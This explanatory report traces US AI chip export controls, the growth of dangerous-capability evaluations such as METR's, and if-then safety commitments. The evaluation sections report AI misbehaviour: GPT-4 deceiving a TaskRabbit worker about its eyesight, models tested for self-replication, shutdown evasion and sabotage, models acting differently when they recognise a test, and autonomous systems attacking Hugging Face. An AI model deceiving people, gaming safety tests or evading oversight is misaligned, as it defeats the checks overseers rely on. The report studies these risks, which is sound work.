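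Biden approved the China controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. That August, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. The same month, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. A former official said the exercises had created an "enabling environment" for steps already under way. The crisis was not quite one of Kingdon's policy windows, because Biden had already approved the controls, and it probably affected their timing more than the decision to impose them.

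Most of this account comes from people who took part. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ranks CSET and the commission as the two most influential outside institutions in the debate, but he has known Buchanan since their Harvard days. A better reason to believe the CSET work mattered is that its authors held the relevant jobs while the administration wrote the rule.

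### Where the rule departed from the advice

The table compares Khan's advice of January 2021 with the rule of October 2022. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official responsible, explained the thresholds most plainly when answering exporters' questions in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (2022).

| Khan's advice | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| Presume that Chinese factories will not get a licence | Same |
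| Choose a cut-off from 45 nm to 5 nm (28 or 16 nm would hold up better than 45 nm) | 16 or 14 nm and below for processors, with separate limits for memory chips |
| Spare factories in China that belong to American or allied firms | Case-by-case review for such factories |
| Go easy on foreign engineers working in the United States | The new China licence requirement does not cover sharing technology with them |
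| Act together with the other producing countries, or not at all | The United States acted alone |
| Reach foreign-made chips through US law only if cooperation fails | Reached them immediately |
| Keep selling chips to civilian customers | Presumption of denial for the most advanced chips, whoever the buyer |
| Vet large purchases of cloud computing | No such requirement |

The rule closely follows Khan's recommendations on factories. The United States acted without its allies, which he had advised against. But he had also written that controlling American tools first would put "skin in the game" and encourage the Dutch and Japanese to join. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, used the same phrase in October 2022 to explain why the administration hadn't waited. The phrase is common, so his use of it doesn't prove that Khan influenced him. The tactic worked, since both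 countries agreed in January 2023 to follow the American lead.

The chip rule goes directly against Khan and Flynn's advice. Khan had warned that broad restrictions on chip sales could "severely and irreparably" damage the American industry, and that Chinese customers spent far more on foreign chips than Beijing spent on subsidies for its own chipmakers. He and Flynn had wanted strict limits on chipmaking tools, even for old 45 nm technology, and lenient limits on chips. The administration was more lenient about tools than they had proposed in 2020 and much stricter about chips. Neither paper can have been the blueprint for the chip ban, even though one of the two researchers helped design it.

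### Testing the A100 and the A800

A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. The first concerned processing performance:

*T* × *b* ≥ 4,800

where *T* is the number of trillions of operations that the chip can perform each second and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Multiplying by *b* prevents a chip from counting as faster just because it uses shorter numbers. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding both directions together. This matters for AI because the chips that train a large model must keep passing results to one another.

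The bureau told sellers to use the highest figures that the manufacturer advertised, so a datasheet is enough to apply the test. NVIDIA's *A100 Datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. It also lists 624 trillion for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but that figure doesn't count under the rule. The A100 exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. It therefore exceeded the first threshold by 4% and met the second exactly. Officials very probably started from the A100 and set the limits just low enough to include it.

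Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It still scored 4,992 on processing, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach the limits. This explains the wording of Nvidia's statement to Reuters, reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, that the A800 passed the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

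Officials closed this gap in October 2023 with a revised rule that banned the A800 and a similar version of the H100. The Commerce Department had earlier proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused. This dispute was within the government, and a paper published in 2021 could not have settled it.

The arithmetic also indicates that whoever drafted the chip test had AI in mind, whatever reasons the government gave. Simulations of nuclear weapons generally need 64-bit numbers, and the best 64-bit speed on the A100 datasheet is 19.5 trillion operations a second. That gives a score of 1,248, about a quarter of the limit. The A100 crosses the limit only with the less precise formats that AI developers use. The rule's separate test for supercomputers does use 64-bit numbers.

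### Huawei, ASML and the unstated reason

The Trump administration had already started to restrict China's access to chip technology. In 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. Allen calls this "a humbling experience", because suppliers replied that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. So in 2020 the administration extended the foreign direct product rule, which can apply American controls to goods made anywhere with American technology. This stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The administration also listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China.

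The Dutch had decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. Khan and Flynn praised that decision in their paper as a start on what they were recommending, so the most important refusal came before the recommendation. About three and a half years after the rule, Estevez described to The Wire China a "continuity of action" from Trump to Biden and credited Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser. Chhabra also traces the break with China to the first Trump administration's measures against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE.

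*Countering China's Technonationalism*, published by the Center for a New American Security in the same month of 2020 as Khan and Flynn's CSET paper, also urged democracies to rethink exports of advanced technology, using chips as its example. By contrast, CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. Officials could find research to support either course and had to choose between them.

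McGuire told The Wire China that he and others had noticed the chokepoint, while the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. This division of credit fits the dates. But Trump's measures mainly targeted named companies, so a Chinese firm not on the list could still buy as many A100s as it could afford. Biden's rule applied to a type of chip and a whole country, which is harder to explain as a simple continuation of Trump's policy.

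The bureau justified the controls on military and humanitarian grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. Khan and Flynn had given much the same reasons, so the official text can't show whether officials were also thinking about much more capable future AI.

Allen asked Buchanan about this in the December 2024 conversation recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Buchanan said he had been convinced that computing power was important for AI since before he entered government, but he would not say what his colleagues had been thinking in 2022. He said China's military use of the chips was beyond dispute, and "that's kind of all you need". He gave much of the credit to Sullivan and the president because they were willing to hear the argument from "a bunch of tech folks"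 before ChatGPT existed.

Chhabra was more open nine months later in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that the development of language models had been a big focus in 2022, and that nuclear modelling was just the easiest use to explain. He also said that weapons modelling did not need enough chips for export controls to affect it much. By then Chhabra was working for Anthropic, which supports the controls, and his account makes him look good by implying that he foresaw ChatGPT. But the 16-bit arithmetic in the rule makes what he said credible.

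Estevez, a career defence official, had reached a similar position in a different way. He believed that American forces should never enter a fair fight, and he expected AI to run much of future warfare. Someone with his background could have supported the chip ban without reading anything from CSET.

The Trump administration already wanted to hold back China's chip industry, so that aim probably did not come from research. Research more likely supplied the AI framing, the idea that computing power limits what a country can do with AI and that chips should be controlled for that reason. Buchanan had argued in print for the importance of computing power before he took office. When Kendler explained the rule to exporters, she quoted the commission's 2021 report only on the military and civilian value of AI, and made the connection to advanced chips in her own words. The technical design owed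 more to the researchers themselves than to their published work. Khan's papers anticipate most of what the rule did to factories, but they describe AI chips by type and contain nothing like the test of 4,800 and 600. He and his colleagues were in the government when it needed people who could write such a test.

### From a ban to a bargaining chip

The Biden administration kept adding to the controls. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. A month later, in its last days, it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which limited chip exports to much of the world because officials feared that chips were reaching China through third countries. Under the rule, a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with the United States could still buy very large numbers of chips, as long as it met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and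 remote access. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass", and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, demanded its removal.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the diffusion rule. Estevez disputes this, saying the administration only announced that it would not enforce the rule, which is "still on the books". The difference has had little practical importance for chip sellers so far, though a later administration might find it useful.

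Chip sales to China then became part of trade negotiations. Trump's officials banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers, and in August 2025 they allowed it again in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Later Trump let Nvidia sell the H200. Estevez says he would have refused, because the H200 is "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". He is right about the multiple. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

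The researchers' old offices lost their power at about the same time. In April 2025 Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed the directorate, which had played a key part in designing the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30% of its export control policy and licensing staff. Government jobs gave the CSET group far more influence than their papers could have, but much of that influence depended on who held those jobs.

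The second Trump administration's policy looks more like Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper than Biden's did. It has allowed chip sales to China while tightening some controls on chipmaking tools. In August 2025 it required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to equip their own factories in China. Defenders of the chip sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Maintaining that dependence was the stated purpose of Khan and Flynn's plan and the first phrase of the paper's title. In 2021 Khan also suggested that the United States could offer looser export controls in trade talks if China cut its chip subsidies.

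Khan originally wanted governments to keep chips from military buyers and to track the rest. In 2025, when Trump was considering allowing sales to China of a weaker version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300, Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Estevez and Chhabra reject the argument that sales keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. They say China buys a technology until it can make its own, then pushes the foreign supplier out. If they are right, the original case for civilian sales was mistaken, and abandoning it improved the policy.

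### Did the controls slow China down?

Khan expected that strict controls on equipment would freeze China's advanced factories or even shrink them. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made in China, although American controls were meant to keep Huawei and SMIC from getting past 10 nm. Analysts at CSIS called this a legitimate breakthrough but said China was still behind the best chipmakers. The chip is not quite a fair test of Khan's prediction, because Khan assumed that all the producing countries would act together from the start, whereas Dutch and Japanese controls came later than the American ones and remained looser.

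In 2021 Khan said that a commercial Chinese EUV machine was at least ten years away and that a working prototype could come years before a commercial one. There have since been reports of a Chinese EUV prototype, which McGuire discusses in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, but Khan's forecast could still be right.

Chinese AI models are close to American ones by some measures, which critics of the controls take as proof of failure. Estevez replies that nobody in the bureau had expected a huge gap. He considers export controls a way to gain time and thinks they have slowed China. TIME reported that the strength of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, strongly suggested that smuggled chips were being used for training. If so, the model is evidence of poor enforcement and of how much Chinese developers still wanted American chips.

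The controls restrict the supply of computing, and Estevez told The Wire China that the Chinese themselves still say their biggest shortfall is access to high-end computing. Without the best chipmaking equipment, he said, they have to link weaker chips, which costs more and uses more power. Huawei said in April 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model could run on its chips, but Estevez thinks this is more about running finished models than training them.

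Chhabra thinks the useful question is where China would be if it had the chips as well as its engineers and electricity. Nobody can observe that, and some critics argue that the controls drove Chinese companies to develop replacements faster than they would have otherwise. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* answers that China had adopted the goal of replacing American chips two years before Trump first took office. It also says that China redoubled the effort after his trade war and the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei, which leaves some room for the critics' view. But that increase came before October 2022, so it can't have been a response to the CSET group's rule.

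Khan's fear for the American industry has not come true. Nvidia's revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster. By 2025 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. Khan wrote before the boom that followed ChatGPT, without which the ban might have cost the company much more.

### Checking where a chip is

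Chip smuggling has created an opening for another research idea. Estevez says the bureau has about 175 enforcement officers, too few to track chips that a factory in Asia sells legally to one country and a trader then moves to another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Estevez says that on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, American prosecutors were indicting people for smuggling the same type of chip.

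In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* that manufacturers build security features into AI chips to help enforce rules about who used them and how. One feature would let a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

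Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, sixteen months after the CNAS report, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. The bill would require controlled chips to have location verification before export, starting within six months of enactment, and would require sellers to report signs that a chip had been diverted. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. Unlike the 2022 licence requirement, none of these steps imposed a legal obligation.

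Location checks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a foreign data centre, because those chips are where their owner said they would be. Estevez considers this kind of remote access a bigger risk than smuggling, which he thinks cannot deliver chips in the volumes that China needs. In January 2021, Khan had proposed addressing it by having cloud companies verify the identity of anyone buying a very large amount of computing and ask what it was for. More than five years later, Estevez still described remote access as a gap that needed closing.

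## Capability evaluations: from outside experiments to government testing

Compute thresholds and export controls deal with what goes into a model, while a capability evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. In early 2023 a few outside researchers ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. By late 2026 the US government was asking developers for up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, and six outside evaluators were working in Anthropic's offices.

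### From a harm to a score

An evaluator begins with a harm and works out what a model would have to do to cause it. For example, a model that escaped from its developer would need to rent a server, install a copy of itself there, earn or steal money to pay the bills and deal with whatever went wrong. The evaluator turns each step into a task with a clear test of success. The model gets several attempts at each task, using a program called scaffolding that lets it run commands and use a web browser. Skilled people usually try the same tasks for comparison. Finally, someone has to use the score to decide whether to release the model, release it with extra safeguards or not release it yet.

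METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested GPT-5 this way in August 2025, in one of several outside assessments that OpenAI arranged. METR considered whether the model might speed up AI research dangerously, copy itself and evade shutdown, or sabotage the company that built it. Each of these would take long stretches of unsupervised computer work, so METR measured how long a job the model could handle alone.

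METR had already timed skilled people on a collection of software tasks, which took them anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. It ran the model on the tasks and fitted a curve of this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for it, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes (plausible range about 1 to 4.5 hours). It succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. These figures imply that *k* is roughly 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person eight hours.

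METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways. It would have worried much more about a time horizon of around 40 hours, some 17 times GPT-5's. Evaluators need a margin like this because a score can understate a model's abilities. Better scaffolding or a larger token budget may raise the score. In earlier tests, METR had let OpenAI's o3 use up to 16 million tokens on a task, compared with 2 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR did not expect bigger budgets to help much, because the agents of the time stopped making progress quite early.

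### The experiment came before the paper

METR started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to the group's own account, reposted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, ARC was a small theory organisation under the researcher Paul Christiano until it hired Beth Barnes in 2022 to explore independent testing of the newest models. The project became a separate organisation in 2023 and changed its name.

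OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 and Claude. The group tested whether either model could gain resources, copy itself and cope with unexpected obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) later called this "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR dates its first public report on the work to 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Longterm Wiki, the models could not complete even fairly basic steps towards replicating on their own.

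The public mostly remembers one episode from the testing. GPT-4 needed a human's help to get past a check meant to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and pretended to have poor eyesight. The story drew more attention than ARC Evals had anticipated. It is weak evidence of danger, because the model failed at the larger job, but non-specialists could easily understand it.

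Kinniment and colleagues then set out the method in full. They gave agents built on GPT-4 and Claude 12 tasks, ranging from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign to trick people into giving up their passwords. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The GPT-4 version that OpenAI launched completed three more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had not trained it for such tasks. Testing an early version can therefore understate the danger of the released product. The group also limited its conclusion to casual users who could not retrain the models.

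*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) turned this kind of testing into a policy proposal. Its 21 authors included people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Christiano, Whittlestone, Clark and Anderljung. The paper was concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine capabilities to test for, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, and separately called for "alignment evaluations" of whether a model was inclined to use such capabilities harmfully.

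Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test a model during training, before release and afterwards, and to delay or pause training if the results were bad enough. They asked governments to set up formal reporting of results, require outside audits of highly capable models, and write the tests into rules on release. They cited ARC's test as work already under way, so in this case the experiment preceded the policy paper.

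### Into the White House and other laboratories

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with independent experts. The tests would cover subjects including biological and cyber risks and whether a model could copy itself. The promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.

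Self-copying by AI models was an unusual danger for a government document to mention in 2023. ARC Evals had reported on it four months earlier, after testing models from two of the seven companies. This is a closer match than a shared round number such as 10^26. The idea probably reached the document through the companies, since they were making the promises and two of them had had their models tested, although officials could also have read about it in OpenAI's account of GPT-4. The timing is less impressive. ARC Evals began in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, but Shevlane and colleagues published only two months before the White House announcement.

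The method also spread in ways that citations don't show. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outsider, the programmer Thomas Broadley, wrote an agent from scratch and repeated the 12-task study. Broadley later joined METR. Mary Phuong, a co-author of the Shevlane paper, was already building a manipulation test at Google DeepMind, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. By 2024 Phuong and colleagues had tested Google's Gemini models in five areas of risk, including self-proliferation, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. METR published sample tasks and the software it used to run them, so that others didn't have to build their own from nothing.

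Researchers also moved into government. Christiano later led AI safety work at the American AI safety institute, and Jade Leung, who had co-written the Shevlane paper while at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British one. In February 2023, before GPT-4 was public, Leung had helped organise a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. An institute that hired such people could start testing without first inventing a method.

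Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies, OpenAI said that the US and British institutes had examined early versions of its o3 model and candidates for release, alongside METR and two other private groups. Biden's executive order had required developers above its compute threshold to share test results, until Trump revoked the order.

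### Thirty days' notice

Trump's administration returned to testing in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to hack. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* summarises the order Trump signed on 2 June, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability. Models that scored above some level would be "covered frontier models", and the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for their developers. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

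The order therefore uses a capability test to trigger government scrutiny, whereas Biden's used a count of operations. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this a sounder basis than the 2023 order's, because a benchmark can show when a model has become dangerous. But the test covers much less than Shevlane and colleagues proposed, since it measures only hacking. It is also classified, so outside researchers cannot check it.

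The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent cause was Amazon's report of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards, and that the decision rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable.

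The legal basis was also strained. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But the Commerce Department's own bureau does not count potential access as a release of technology, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The abandoned AI diffusion rule would have created the category covering model weights.

Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, less than three weeks later. In the meantime, OpenAI had changed its plans for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials approved a broad release on about 8 July and reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August, but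 did not publish it.

Adam Conner wrote that article and returned to the subject in October for Lawfare, a website on national security law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Nobody outside it knows, among other things, which models it covers, who may read the framework, or whether a participating company may still share a model with a foreign government. The last question could matter to the British institute, which also tests American models.

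Conner works for a think tank that opposes Trump, but he concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. His description fits what happened in June and July, when two companies changed who could use their models because officials wanted them to. But these are only two cases, one forced withdrawal and one agreed delay, and while the framework remains secret it is hard to tell whether later releases also needed permission. The James Madison Institute, which is politically far from Conner, similarly fears that any checkpoint for new models will become a political tool. It would prefer that companies agree to give CAISI a few weeks with a new model.

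### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Private evaluators have gained a different kind of access. METR used to work mostly with what a company chose to send. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, using an unredacted copy and other materials from the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, then approved which private facts METR could disclose.

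In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after autonomous OpenAI systems had attacked the company Hugging Face. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, which would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication.

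This improved on the previous terms, which *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes. Under those terms, Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

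| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Staff or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
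| What evaluators can say about the cuts | Whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who worked at METR and now runs the research group Nightingale. She objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to staff. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved. OpenAI told NPR that such schemes have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

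The first major results from Anthropic show why the right to describe redactions matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it had been unable to discuss. Readers can therefore see how much of the argument is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence.

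### Can't, won't and must

A failed test is decent evidence that a model can't do something if the evaluator tried hard to make it succeed. Shevlane and colleagues recalled that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it much more capable. Results also depend on how the evaluator defines the capability. *ANCHOR* cites research in which 11 of 32 AI systems could already replicate themselves, which had seemed remote in 2023. Copying a model's files to another machine is much easier than earning the money to keep the copy running, so two tests of "replication" can produce very different results.

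Showing that a capable model won't misbehave is harder. If it misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 10,000 trials with no misbehaviour, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000, so a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still misbehave 30,000 times a day. This also assumes that the trials resemble real use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that companies may have just trained their models to do well on the existing tests.

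For GPT-5, METR could base the case for safety mostly on what the model was unable to do, but that argument is becoming harder to make. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Once a model is that capable, the case for safety has to rest more on its behaviour and on the controls around it.

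A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated this, and METR raised the same worry about Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. Evaluators can respond by examining what a model did when nobody was testing it. Apollo plans to look for sabotage in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and Transluce will read models' raw reasoning and transcripts from past training runs. Only the developer has these records, which is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the company. Examining them doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model might also suspect that someone is watching its ordinary work.

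Evaluators need a company's consent to see its records. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model. METR has warned readers not to treat it as an auditor, and it thought outside testing was limited more by companies' willingness to share information than by METR's own capacity. Money is less of a constraint than it was. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Rivalry between companies helps a little, as when Altman matched Anthropic's promise, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests.

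Evaluators can rarely make anyone act on a bad result. METR used to say on its website that decisions about models with a significant risk of global catastrophe "can't lie only with the company that creates it". Companies have promised to tie certain protections to test results, and the European Union's AI Act requires testing for models above its compute threshold. In the United States, the only forced withdrawal so far did not result from a formal evaluation. METR's finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date the finding referred to, and METR had no power to restrict the models in the meantime.

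## If-then commitments: the idea and its adoption by companies

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance that if tests show a model has reached a specified capability, the developer will have specified protections in place or stop work until it does. Anthropic published the first company document of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026 eleven other companies had similar safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

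### A novice, a model and a weapon

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and very few of them want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone.

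The developer first names the capability that would create the risk. Karnofsky calls this capability a tripwire. In his example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

The developer then commits to two protections if the model crosses the tripwire. First, it must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks. Second, it must store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. A developer that can't provide both protections should not release the model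 or even keep it, which probably means pausing development as soon as there are warning signs.

The developer needs a test to see the signs in time. Researchers can't run the most direct one, which would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could make the weapon. They can instead substitute a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat window to learn where novices need help. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, and this uncertainty later became one of Anthropic's main difficulties.

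Anthropic (2023) quantified "in time" in the first version of its policy. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. If danger begins at an effective compute of *D*, a model tested just below *D*/6 would not trigger the test, but the next test would come just below 4*D*/6, or two-thirds of the dangerous level. Even with the worst timing, the company would find out before the model became dangerous.

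This works only if the company knows roughly where *D* is. A year later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It removed the number from the policy.

### A proposal that came out a week late

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the general proposal behind it, came out on 26 September, when METR was still called ARC Evals. The work had gone on in private, so the order of these dates is misleading about where the framework began. Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating it. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and METR's Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

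METR wanted each developer to state five things: which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with its current protections, what those protections were, how it would test for the capabilities, what it would do if a model had them, and how outsiders could check that it kept its word. Shevlane and colleagues already wanted developers to pause after bad results. METR added that a company should decide beforehand which result would require which protection.

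The people involved were close to one another. Open Philanthropy had funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and went to work for the company in January 2025. Christiano was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult before it changes the policy. These ties make the route from the idea to its adoption unusually easy to trace, but they also made it unusually short, because Anthropic was probably the large developer that needed the least persuading.

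Karnofsky's Carnegie paper appeared a year after the first policy and explained a practice already under way. By then three companies had detailed frameworks and sixteen had said they would write one. In a second paper that December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) observed that companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they had chosen them. He suggested that a tripwire should mark a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, and that inexpensive precautions should not be enough to prevent it. He sketched six candidates, including automated AI research and a sharp rise in the rate at which attackers find new software flaws.

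The companies therefore set the thresholds first, and public research on where to set them came later. Karnofsky defended this order, arguing that thorough research might have taken years while AI kept advancing. Critics who say the field studies problems when it should act have little reason to object to it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

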